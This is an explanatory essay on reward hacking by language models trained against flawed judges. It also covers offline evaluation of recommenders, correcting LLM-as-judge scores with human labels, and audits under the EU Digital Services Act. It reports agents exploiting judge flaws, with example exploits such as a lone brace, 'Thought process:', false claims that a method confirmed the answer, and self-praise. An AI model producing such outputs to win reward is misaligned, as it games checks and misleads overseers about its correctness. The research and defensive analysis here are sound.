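A judge may have many flaws that an agent never exploits. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which flaw an agent would exploit first. They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, with judges that could see the correct answer. That should make judging easy, but some judges accepted a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:" as a correct solution. Even a 35-billion-parameter model released in 2026 accepted the brace on 85% of problems.

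An agent can only learn to use a flaw if it sometimes produces the flawed output and the judge sometimes rewards it. Lyu and his co-authors call the product of these two rates the flaw's exposure. For $N$ outputs per training step, the expected number of rewarded flawed outputs is

$$N \times \text{propensity} \times \text{false-positive rate}.$$

The agent produced 256 outputs per step. Suppose 2% of them claim that some advanced method has confirmed the answer, and the judge accepts 61% of these. That gives $256 \times 0.02 \times 0.61$, or about 3.1 rewarded outputs per step. Suppose another 1% assert that the answer follows from certain theorems, without working it out, and the judge accepts 90% of these, which gives about 2.3. The agent should learn the claim about advanced methods first because it is rewarded more often per step, even though the judge accepts a larger share of the appeals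 to theorems.

The main experiment had 36 training runs, seven judges and 14 known patterns of this sort. The researchers counted exploitation as having taken hold when wrong but accepted outputs of one pattern rose by at least 5 percentage points and stayed up at the next check. This happened in 12 runs. In all 12, the pattern that took hold first had the highest exposure. It had the highest false-positive rate in only six of those runs and the highest propensity in only two.

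Six further runs tested the idea more strictly. In each, the agent started with two main patterns, one it produced more often and one the judge accepted more often. The researchers recorded their predictions before training. Exposure correctly predicted the winning pattern in all six runs, and exploitation began within the predicted range of steps. False-positive rate alone would have predicted the wrong pattern in four runs, and propensity alone in the other two. One run paired the two claims in the example above, and the more common one won, as predicted, after 50 or 60 steps.

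These are strong results for predicting which flaw comes first, but Lyu and his co-authors had to plant the patterns. The original model produced them 19 times in 174,760 answers, about one-seventieth of the rate needed for any to take hold as the winning patterns did. So before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the agent on examples that included the flawed outputs. These outputs made up about a quarter of the examples in the main runs and 3% to 3.8% in the two-pattern runs. Three control runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The study therefore provides little evidence about how often such flaws emerge by themselves, and a larger agent might find flaws that nobody had listed.

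Difficulty also mattered. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 21 runs on hard problems that started with planted patterns, and in none of the 12 runs on easy ones. GRPO rewards an answer for scoring higher than other answers to the same prompt. On hard problems, the vulnerable judges accepted only about a fifth of the answers early in training, so an accepted answer had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems they accepted nearly two-thirds, and the advantage was 0.7 to 0.8. This difference is a plausible cause of the contrast, though some of it may arise because the two sets of problems came partly from different sources. The result is a problem for relying on exploration, since hard problems are where an agent most needs to find something new.

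The first flaw to take hold didn't always last. In three of the four runs where the more common pattern took hold first, the other pattern overtook it 10 to 130 steps later and had replaced it by the end. Once a pattern fills most of a group of answers, it no longer stands out from the group. A pattern that the judge accepts even more often can then gain, provided the agent still produces it. In the fourth run, the agent had stopped producing the other pattern, and the first one remained. More exploration might well have kept the agent producing both. Noise has a similar effect in the DeepMind model, where occasional showings let the faster-growing item take over.

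Patching one flaw at a time helped little. When the researchers repeated two runs with the winning pattern blocked, a different pattern took hold only 10 steps later than the first had in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

Lyu and his co-authors did not vary how much the agent explored, but exposure suggests how exploration could matter. Suppose an agent produces a flawed output once in 10,000 answers and the judge accepts it 90% of the time. Over 300 steps, that yields about seven rewarded outputs, whereas the patterns that took hold in the main runs had first been rewarded between 234 and 804 times. If exploration made the flaw 100 times as common, its exposure would be about 2.3 rewarded outputs per step, which is in the range where patterns took hold. Exploration could also make a rare correct method 100 times as common. Whether the agent benefits depends on whether the judge rewards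 the correct method more than the flaw.

The planted patterns provide some evidence for the first half of this claim. Lyu and colleagues planted each pattern at different rates in different runs. Across the four main judges, there were 112 cases at each rate. None led to exploitation at the lowest rate, two did at the middle rate, and seven did at the highest. The trend narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

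A flaw in a judge may stay harmless only because the agent hasn't found it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added known biases to a judge, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. Their agent began exploiting the bias in six of eight settings, after 68 to 478 steps. They suspect the rewarded behaviour was too rare in the other two for the agent to discover it in time. Biases that seldom coincided with good answers also took longer to find, they think because finding them requires more exploration.

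At the other extreme, an agent that already produces many flawed answers doesn't need exploration to find them. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), 56% of the test answers that the checker accepted were already wrong when GRPO training began. After training had sampled only 320 more answers, that share was 98%. The checker's acceptance rate had risen from 69.5% to 99.4%, while correctness had fallen from 30.5% to 2.2%.

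Exploring too little may cause reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes agents trained on small grid-based tasks in which the visible reward left out a hidden measure of safety. It attributes the failures to capable agents settling on a rewarding shortcut before they discover the safe strategy. But it suggests that standard exploration methods probably would not fix this. If the shortcut earns at least as much as the safe strategy, an agent that tries both has no reason to prefer the safe one.

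### Do explored outputs need independent labels?

When a recommender shows someone an unfamiliar video, it gets a new response from the person whose taste it is trying to learn, but an agent that writes an unfamiliar answer gets only another score from the same judge.

The difference is one of degree. A click is a poor measure of value, so a recommender that explores for clicks will also find clickbait. Exploration can help an agent whose judge is mostly right about the new answers, but if the judge is wrong about them, exploring further only produces more misjudged answers. An obvious proposal is to have some of the explored answers labeled by a person, a reliable program or another source that doesn't share the judge's mistakes.

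Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, show how well this can work. Their agent, a 9-billion-parameter model, wrote 16 answers to each prompt. A set of 100 small networks, built on the reward model, predicted which of any two answers a person would prefer. The system then asked for a label on the pair that the networks disagreed about most, and it updated both the reward model and the agent as labels came in. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the agent did as well as one trained conventionally on 200,000. Some of the gain came from labelling the agent's latest answers, and some from choosing informative pairs. (The paper also projects a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but that is an extrapolation.)

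In this experiment, a larger reward model based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback supplied the labels in place of people. The same model also scored the final results. The experiment therefore shows that exploration is an efficient way to learn the preferences of whoever supplies the labels, but it can't show whether the agent also learned to exploit that labeller's mistakes.

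Fresh labels also work better when combined with old ones. In simulations from *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, reward models trained on labels from every round led to much better agents than those trained only on labels from the latest round.

Two other experiments suggest that which answers get the independent labels matters a great deal. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics without a judge. Each model answered each problem several times, and training treated its most common answer as correct. This worked at first, then collapsed as the model became surer of its mistakes. The researchers then supplied the true answers to 20% of the problems, chosen in different ways. The table gives the average score on six mathematics benchmarks.

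| True answers supplied | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20%, at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20%, where the correction changes the reward most | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| 20%, by the researchers' predictor, with doubtful problems dropped | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Random labels made almost no difference. Targeted labels, in the third row, helped the two larger models, but they aren't a practical method because finding the problems to label requires knowing the true answers in advance. The predictor in the fourth row doesn't need those answers, and it came within a point or so of full labelling for two of the models. Part of its success came from discarding problems on which the model's own consensus looked unreliable, so leaving out a bad reward can sometimes be as useful as correcting it.

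Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of the proposal in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*. They used GRPO to train agents on programming tasks with a weak checker that the agents could fool and a limited number of checks by a stronger one. Using the stronger checks where training would reinforce a successful hack most brought hacking close to zero. The same number of random checks, with the same penalty for a caught hack, did not. Targeted checking used 28% as many labels as checking everything, and its final accuracy was within about two percentage points. GRPO reinforces a hack most when few other answers to the prompt pass, which is also why exploitation in the experiment by Lyu and his co-authors occurred on hard problems.

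Random checks work poorly because they miss most flawed outputs. If a flaw needs a few hundred rewarded outputs to take hold, as in that experiment, checking a random 1% of the agent's outputs would catch only two to eight of those before then, and the rest would keep their rewards.

The evidence supports using independent labels, but it doesn't show that a few are enough. None of the three experiments tested the exact case in question. Asghari and his co-authors varied exploration but had no fixed, flawed judge. The other two experiments varied the labels but not the amount of exploration, and neither used a language model as the judge. Someone still needs to train agents with more and less exploration against the same flawed judge, with and without independent labels for the unusual answers.

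Developers who do this would also have to keep some labels out of training. Once a label affects the reward, the agent can learn to exploit the labeller's mistakes, so the label can no longer serve as an independent check.

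## How to estimate the value of what was never shown

Exploration exposes users to some recommendations that turn out badly, so platform operators would rather know in advance whether a new policy is worth trying. Counterfactual evaluation uses existing logs to estimate how the new policy would have done if it had been making the choices at the time.

A common offline test counts how many of the clicks in an old log a new policy would have predicted, but this can pick the wrong policy. Suppose a page has room for one video, and the old policy picked at random, showing video A 90% of the time and video B 10% of the time. In 1,000 visits, A got 450 clicks from 900 showings and B got 60 clicks from 100, so the click rate was 50% for A and 60% for B. Yet a policy that always shows A matches 450 of the 510 logged clicks, while one that always shows B matches only 60. The test favors policies that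 resemble the old one, because the old policy determined how often users had a chance to click each video.

### Giving rare showings more weight

Let $\pi_0(a)$ be the old policy's propensity for item $a$, $\pi(a)$ the new policy's, and $\bar r(a)$ the share of users who click on the item when they see it. The new policy's average clicks per visit are

$$V(\pi)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,\bar r(a)=\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}\,\bar r(a).$$

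The second sum is an average over what the old policy shows, with each showing multiplied by the ratio of the two propensities. We can therefore estimate it from a log of $n$ showings, where $r_i$ is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise:

$$\hat V=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i)}{\pi_0(a_i)}\,r_i.$$

This is inverse propensity weighting. Suppose the new policy would show A 20% of the time and B 80%. Each click on A then gets a weight of 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, and each click on B gets a weight of 0.8/0.1, or 8. The estimate is

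$$\frac{450\times\frac{0.2}{0.9}+60\times 8}{1000}=\frac{100+480}{1000}=0.58,$$

compared with a logged average of 0.51. The new policy looks better because it would show the better video more often.

Statisticians had long used such weights in surveys and medical studies. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, applied them to the advertisements on Microsoft's Bing search engine. They randomly varied the score an advertisement needed to appear above the search results, so that they could use a single log to estimate the effects of many other thresholds. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, brought the approach to recommender systems.

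Schnabel and colleagues showed that an unweighted test can rank the worse of two sets of predictions as the better one. They started with a complete table of film ratings, then revealed about 5% of it, with low ratings less likely to appear, as in real data. The first set of predictions wrongly gave five stars to some one-star films. The second gave five stars to some four-star films, a much smaller mistake. The true average errors were 0.102 stars for the first set and 0.026 for the second, but the unweighted estimates were 0.011 and 0.173. On average, the weighted estimates matched the true errors to three decimal places.

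The method works best when the old policy chose partly at random, with known probabilities. Otherwise, a log of recommendations can mislead if something unrecorded influenced both what users saw and what they clicked. Bottou and colleagues illustrate this problem with two kidney stone treatments. A less invasive treatment succeeded in 83% of cases and open surgery in 78%, yet surgery did better both for small stones (93% against 87%) and for large ones (73% against 69%). Doctors had mostly given the less invasive treatment to patients with small stones, who were easier to cure. When users choose what to rate, researchers also have to estimate the propensities. Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, tried to separate users' tastes from the recommender's influence using only one table of ratings. They had to assume, among other things, that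 the recommender's influence was limited.

No weighting can help with an item that the old policy never showed. Suppose the new policy would show A 20% of the time, B 70% and a new video, C, 10%. From the log, we estimate that A and B would together bring 0.52 clicks per visit. C could add anything from 0 to 0.10, so the total lies between 0.52 and 0.62, before allowing for chance. Another million visits under the old policy wouldn't narrow that range. Bottou and colleagues calculate separate intervals for the uncertainty due to too little data and too little exploration, so engineers can tell whether to keep collecting data or change how they collect it.

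### Variance, clipping and doubly robust estimates

The estimate of 0.58 has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.12, compared with ±0.03 for the logged average of 0.51, because the new policy shows B 80% of the time and the log contains only 100 showings of B. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$, which Schnabel and colleagues also tested, reduces the margin here to about ±0.08 but usually adds a small bias.

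The estimate is less reliable for items the old policy showed less often. If the old policy showed an item once in 1,000 visits and the new one would show it half the time, its weight is 500, and a single click changes the estimate by 0.5.

Clipping caps the weights, which reduces variance but adds bias. In the two-video example, a cap of 5 would give a steadier estimate, but it would be 0.40 instead of 0.58, which is far too low. Bottou and colleagues instead gave the most extreme cases a weight of zero and widened their interval to account for the omitted cases.

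Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combined the weights with a model that predicts how users will respond. If $\hat r(a)$ is the predicted click rate for item $a$, the doubly robust estimate is

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\sum_a \pi(a)\,\hat r(a)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i)}{\pi_0(a_i)}\big(r_i-\hat r(a_i)\big).$$

The first part is the model's prediction for the new policy. The second uses the log to correct the model's errors. Suppose the model correctly predicts a 50% click rate for A but predicts only 40% for B. Its estimate for the new policy is then 0.42. The log contains 60 clicks on B, 20 more than the model predicted. Averaged over the whole log with a weight of 8, these extra clicks add 0.16 and raise the estimate to 0.58.

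The doubly robust estimate also holds up when the model is right and the propensities are wrong. Suppose the model is right about both videos, but someone recorded the old propensities as 80% and 20%. Weighting alone would give 0.35. The doubly robust estimate is still 0.58, because the wrong weights are applied to model errors that average zero for each video. The estimate can still be wrong if both the model and the propensities are wrong. With the errors in these two examples combined, it would be 0.50.

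### What recommender companies do now

According to *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024), it is common to train recommenders with methods that divide each prediction error by the probability of observing that rating. If those probabilities are correct, the weighted errors in the log give an unbiased estimate of the average error over all pairs of users and items.

Ziabari, Chan and colleagues at Netflix (2026) write in *From Prompting to Behavioral Alignment* that the live A/B test is still the gold standard for deciding whether to launch a new recommender. But live tests are slow, and offline scores often fail to predict their results. Companies have therefore increasingly trained models to estimate what users would have done, and some researchers have begun to use language models as offline judges.

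Ziabari and colleagues asked a language model whether a user would play something from a row of titles on the Netflix homepage. Without special training, the model could produce equally good arguments for either answer. They had it write arguments for both "play" and "skip" in 1,246 cases, and in 960 of them neither argument contained a factual error. A model trained on what users had done matched the accuracy of Netflix's existing predictor. But its training data came from rows that the homepage had already shown, so its predictions about very different rows would be extrapolations and might be no better than those of older methods.

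These estimates are also of little use for measuring changing tastes. Weighting a click on B by 8 assumes that a user who sees B eight times as often will respond to each showing as before. Bottou and colleagues state this assumption openly when they ask how Bing would have performed "without incurring user or advertiser reactions". They also propose a way to estimate longer-term effects, but only for small changes to a system that has stabilized. Inverse propensity weighting can therefore correct a log for algorithmic confounding but still miss the drift in the DeepMind model, where repeated showings change what the user likes.

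### What an agent's log is missing

The missing data are usually human verdicts, which are slow and expensive to collect. Judge scores are seldom missing, because developers can run a new agent and have the judge score all its answers.

Developers therefore rarely need to reweight an old log of judge scores. Even with perfect weights, reweighting only estimates the average score that the judge would give the new agent, not the agent's value to people. If the judge gives high scores for invented rules or self-praise, the estimate includes those points.

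Developers could instead reweight human verdicts on the old agent's answers, which would at least measure the right thing. For an answer $y$ of $T$ words to a prompt $x$, the weight is a product with one factor per word:

$$w(y)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_0(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the words before word $t$. (Strictly, there is one factor per token, but the principle is the same.) If the new agent is 1% more likely than the old one to choose each word of a 500-word answer, the weight is $1.01^{500}$, or about 145. If it is 1% less likely each time, the weight is about 0.007. Two agents that seem almost identical word by word can therefore produce wildly different weights. *VESPO* (2026) notes that the variance of these weights grows exponentially with the length of the output.

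A common way to measure the damage is the effective sample size,

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which is $n$ when all the weights are equal and close to 1 when a single case dominates. In the two-video example it is about 155 out of 1,000. For text, suppose the logarithm of each word's ratio varies independently, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then 1,000 human verdicts on 50-word answers are worth about 600, but 1,000 verdicts on 500-word answers are worth only about seven.

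Long sequences of decisions cause the same problem outside text. Lee et al. (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, tried to evaluate a language model's treatment choices using the records of 500 patients treated by doctors. Even though they capped the ratio at each step, the effective sample size was 2.1, and one patient carried about 63% of the total weight.

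Developers also use these weights in training, when an agent learns from answers that a slightly older version wrote. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) explains that practical systems limit extreme weights even though this adds some bias. *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026) raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1, choosing the highest power that keeps the effective sample size at a target. This can steady a training update, but in an evaluation it pulls the estimate towards the old agent's average. When the power is 0, the estimate equals that average.

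A high effective sample size doesn't guarantee a reliable estimate either. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) compared five language-model systems on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and treated GPT-5's verdicts as the truth. Weighting the logged answers put pairs of systems in the right order only 38% of the time. Smoothing the weights spread the influence more evenly over the logged answers and raised the effective sample size from less than 1% of the log to more than 80%, but the ordering was still right only 47% of the time. Smoothing couldn't add the kinds of answers the log lacked, and only 19% to 49% of the logged answers resembled what a meaningfully different system would typically write.

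Doubly robust methods have had more success in training. In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) use pairs of answers in which a person has picked the better one to estimate how often people would prefer a new policy's answers to the original policy's. Their method combines a model of people's preferences with a model of how the original answers were generated. In a test on film reviews, where the correct figure was 0.681, the error became small with enough data if either model was right. If both were wrong, the error hardly fell after 800 comparisons.

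When Xu and colleagues used this estimate to train a model to summarize Reddit posts, its summaries beat those of seven related methods between 57.5% and 98.5% of the time. GPT-4o judged the summaries, so the win rates measure another language model's preferences. The guarantee also assumes that the weights stay within some limit, and in practice the method clips them. The estimate can correct for a poor model of the human labels, but it would not detect mistaken labels that the model reproduced perfectly.

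### Correcting the judge with a random sample

The simplest way round the weights is to ask people about the *new* agent's answers. Suppose the judge accepts 94% of them. Developers draw 200 at random and have people check them. The judge accepts 188 of the 200, but people accept only 40. On the sample, the judge's acceptance rate is 148/200, or 74 percentage points, too high. Subtracting that error from the overall figure gives

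$$0.94+\frac{40-188}{200}=0.94-0.74=0.20.$$

So about 20% of the agent's answers are acceptable to people, not 94%.

This is the doubly robust formula in an easier setting. The judge replaces the model that predicts users' responses, and the human verdicts correct the judge's errors. Because the new agent wrote the checked answers, every importance weight is 1, and the estimate doesn't require word probabilities.

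The correction doesn't require an accurate judge, but the 200 answers must be a random sample of those that produced the 94%, and the judge must use the same weights, rubric and prompt on both sets. The human verdicts must also measure what the developers care about, which is a serious condition for long technical answers that a checker may misread. Even then, the estimate has sampling error, with a margin of about 6 percentage points either way if the judge accepted every answer that people accepted.

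In this example, the judge doesn't improve the estimate. People accepted 40 of 200 answers, which gives an estimate of 20% on its own, with a slightly smaller margin of error. The judge helps only when its verdicts track people's closely enough to reduce the effect of an unlucky sample. If half the answers were good and the judge was right about 95% of both the good and the bad ones, combining 200 human verdicts with a large number of judge scores would give a margin of about 3 points, compared with 7 for the human verdicts alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the underlying trade-off between a small, noisy human sample and a large, biased set of judge scores.

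Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, prefer a different correction. Let $\hat p$ be the share of answers the judge accepts, $q_1$ the share of good answers it accepts and $q_0$ the share of bad answers it rejects. The estimated share of good answers is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, they used this formula to estimate how often people on Chatbot Arena preferred each of six chatbots. Their 95% intervals contained the true figure 95% to 99% of the time, but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

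They also asked whether people's time would be better spent grading answers. For a judge that recognizes good and bad answers equally well, their formula can beat human grading alone only if the judge is right at least 85% of the time and close to half the answers are good. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though stronger ones came closer. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, another set of everyday requests.

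The denominator of the formula, which statisticians call Youden's $J$, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts good and bad answers equally often. When $J$ is small, small errors in the measured acceptance rates cause large errors in the estimate. Suppose the judge in the example accepted all 40 good answers and 148 of the 160 bad ones, so that $J$ is 0.075. The formula still gives 20%, but if the overall acceptance rate were 95% instead of 94%, it would give 33%.

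### Why old human labels expire

The formula that Lee and colleagues use is attractive because developers could measure a judge's error rates once and apply them to many agents. It stays valid when the share of good answers changes, as long as the judge makes each kind of mistake at the same rate as before. Training against the judge breaks that condition. In Wang's experiments with mathematics problems, judges accepted wrong answers at a higher rate as the agents learned.

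Suppose 30% of an agent's answers are good, and the judge accepts 95% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. It accepts 49.5% of answers overall, which overestimates the share of good answers by 19.5 percentage points. After more training, the agent still gives good answers 30% of the time, but it has learned to write bad answers that the judge accepts 90% of the time, so overall acceptance rises to 91.5%. Subtracting the original 19.5-point error would give an estimate of 72%, and using the original error rates in the formula would give 95%. A new random sample would show that the share of good answers is still 30%.

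Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that old labels can mislead even when nobody has trained a model against the judge. Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 percentage points, but both judges were much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The table shows estimates of Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's.

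| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| True gap | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| One set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Sharing the error rates gave a worse estimate than no correction at all, and the true value fell well outside the confidence intervals. The refined subtraction method in the last row got the direction right but greatly overstated the gap, and its 95% interval missed the true value when Mistral Large was the judge. Fresh labels are therefore necessary, but a few hundred may not be enough for a reliable comparison when the judge is this poor. On mathematics questions, where the judges were better and the models almost tied, the separate labels gave estimates within about 1.2 points of the true value.

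Landesberg and Narayan adjust a judge's scores to match more expensive verdicts on one system's answers, then check a small sample from every other system to see whether the adjustment still holds. With expensive verdicts on only 5% of the answers, this method ranked pairs of systems correctly 99% of the time at about a fourteenth of the cost. The check also detected that the adjusted scores for a deliberately unhelpful system were 0.31 too high on average. GPT-5 supplied the expensive verdicts, so the experiment shows how to recover a stronger model's opinions cheaply. The procedure would be the same with human verdicts, but disagreements among people could require larger samples and reduce the savings.

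*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) tries to get more out of old labels by giving more weight to human verdicts on old answers that are close in meaning to the new model's answers. This avoids multiplying word probabilities, and in the paper's simulations it had the lowest error as the old and new models moved further apart. It should work well when the judge makes similar mistakes on similar answers. It is harder to apply to an agent that has discovered a new exploit, because the old answers may contain nothing close to it.

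*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix uses language-model judges to check short explanations of why it recommends a title. The judges' verdicts determine which explanations viewers see, and their feedback guides revisions, but the verdicts don't train the model that writes the explanations. Each week, Netflix draws a new sample of about 300 explanations, and at least three people rate each one. An alert follows if the judge's rate of agreement with the majority falls more than two standard deviations below the raters' average. No alert occurred during a five-week test on tens of millions of viewers.

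Netflix's weekly sample is meant to detect when a judge has gone stale, so it favours newer titles, where problems are most likely. Netflix also adds the ratings to the data for tuning the judge, so they can't later serve as an independent check. Because the sample favours newer titles, a plain average of its ratings would misstate the overall quality of the explanations. Labels aimed at suspicious answers, which were the most useful kind in the programming experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues, have the same problem. Developers who also want to estimate overall quality from such labels can record each answer's chance of selection and divide its label by that chance. This is inverse propensity weighting again, but here the developers choose the probabilities and can keep them from getting too small.

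## External audits and what makes a check independent

Any developer that tests its own system may end up tuning the system on the results, as Netflix does with its weekly ratings. The developer also decides which results to publish. An external audit may avoid both problems, depending on who runs it, what access the auditor has and whether the audited system can learn from the result.

An auditor who wants repeat business from the developer has a reason to be lenient. An auditor who can see only a video site's home page can report what the site recommends, but not why. The easiest thing to overlook is what the system can learn from the audit. Developers should fix the faults an audit finds, but if they adjust the system until it passes the same questions, the audit has become part of the training, and passing it is poor evidence of how the system would do on other questions.

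### Bots, volunteers and company records

The simplest way to audit a recommender doesn't need the platform's permission. Researchers set up automated accounts to watch videos according to some rule, then record what the platform recommends to them. Hosseinmardi and colleagues explain that earlier bots that blindly followed YouTube's recommendations received ideologically biased ones. That alone doesn't show that the recommender made anyone's viewing more biased, because a similar person who ignored the recommendations might have watched equally biased videos. Some of those bots also watched far more extreme material than any real user does.

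Hosseinmardi and colleagues dealt with both problems by giving their bots real people's histories. The gap between the people's viewing and the bots' milder viewing hardly changed over 60 videos, so there was no sign that recommendations alone led the bots further and further towards extremes. A bot can show what YouTube offers an account with a certain history, but it can't become more interested in a subject, so this method would miss the kind of drift in the DeepMind model.

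Volunteers can instead donate records of what they saw and did. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) studied 1,181 Americans who installed a browser extension that logged the pages they visited and the recommendations YouTube showed them, for a median of 133 days in 2020. Among people who didn't already subscribe to channels the researchers classed as alternative or extremist, only 3% watched a video from such a channel because YouTube had recommended it.

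The study's weakness is its small number of heavy viewers. About 1.7% of participants, or roughly 20 people, accounted for 80% of the time spent on alternative channels, and 0.6%, or roughly seven people, accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. The extension ran only in desktop browsers, and the study began after YouTube changed its recommender in 2019, so it couldn't detect people whom the older system had already drawn in. Chen and colleagues treat their count of people drawn in by recommendations as a lower bound.

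A platform's own records cover all its users, but outsiders usually see only the totals that the company chooses to release. YouTube reported that its 2019 changes had cut watch time of borderline videos from "nonsubscribed recommendations" by 70%. According to Chen and colleagues, nobody had independently checked the figure against behavioural data. The figure also excludes recommendations to a channel's own subscribers. In the volunteers' data, 61% of views of alternative channels came from people who subscribed to the channel they were watching, and 93% came from people who subscribed to at least one alternative channel. YouTube's figure could therefore be accurate and still leave out most of the audience.

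Researchers can combine these methods. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) had a media-measurement company's records of the videos people watched, but not of the recommendations shown beside them. They therefore used recommendations recorded by automated accounts that had replayed those viewing histories. This let them score YouTube's lists for relevance, political variety and problematic content. They caution that these scores don't measure the recommender's overall quality, because outsiders can't observe what YouTube is trying to achieve.

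### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act tries to give outsiders better access. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Services are designated under these rules because of their size, and designation does not imply wrongdoing (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining VLOP*). Each year, these companies must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including risks from their algorithms, and take steps to reduce them. Fines for breaking the rules can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

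Article 37 requires an independent audit at least once a year, at the company's expense. The auditor must have access to all relevant data and premises. It can't charge a fee that depends on the result, can't have sold the company related non-audit services in the previous 12 months, and can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. An auditor whose opinion is not fully positive must recommend changes, and the company has a month to report how it will carry them out or justify not doing so.

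Article 40 lets regulators require a company to explain how its recommender works and how the company tests it. It also lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request non-public data to study systemic risks. The company can ask for changes to a request that would expose trade secrets or create a security problem. Researchers can study data that is already public on the platform without full vetting.

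On paper, then, the auditor has far better access than a bot. Its independence is more doubtful, because the company still chooses and pays it. At least one auditor has still been willing to give its client bad news. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, report that FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row and rejected the company's reasons for not checking every visitor's age. Pornhub again refused to introduce the checks, which shows that an audit can identify a problem without getting it fixed.

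Scott and Jahangir also point out that the reports don't establish whether companies are keeping users safe. The reports instead compare each company's conduct with the risks listed in the law.

Regulators have found serious gaps in companies' reports on themselves. On 6 November 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the "rabbit hole" effect of its For You feed, in which watching videos about sadness or body image leads to more of the same. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials called this their first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender. TikTok had identified some of the problems in its own risk assessments. In December, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) made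 a similar complaint about scam advertisements, a risk that had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual risk reports.

Neither finding is final, and both companies can contest them. Still, they are some evidence that a known risk can remain after four years of assessments and audits. They also suggest that assessments have a benefit, since a company that has described a risk in writing can't easily tell a regulator later that it didn't know about it.

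The data-access rules have had less time to work. Vetted researchers could not request non-public data until late October 2025. That December, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. National regulators handle the requests, and MedDMO's *DSA implementation in practice* (2026), a survey of 14 of them, emphasizes that the law's daily operation depends on national institutions and resources.

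### A hidden answer check for a judge

The nearest equivalent for language-model judges is an experiment by Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics problems, then judged them without seeing the correct answers. Training made the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely, and the process repeated. Zhou also kept a hidden anchor, an exact check of each final answer against the dataset's answer key. No judge saw this check, and it never influenced the reward.

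On 1,319 test problems, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy went from 0.21 to 0.20. Without the hidden check, the model would have seemed to be right 94% of the time.

The size of the gap follows from the judge's two kinds of error. If $a$ is the agent's accuracy, $\text{FPR}$ is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and $m$ is the share of correct answers it rejects, then

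$$\text{acceptance} - \text{accuracy} = (1-a)\,\text{FPR} - a\,m.$$

After training, about 80% of the answers were wrong, and the judge accepted about 91% of those, which accounts for a gap of about 0.73. Before training, the judge had accepted 65% of wrong answers. The wrong answers it accepted after training were neatly set out and shorter on average than before, with mistakes in the arithmetic.

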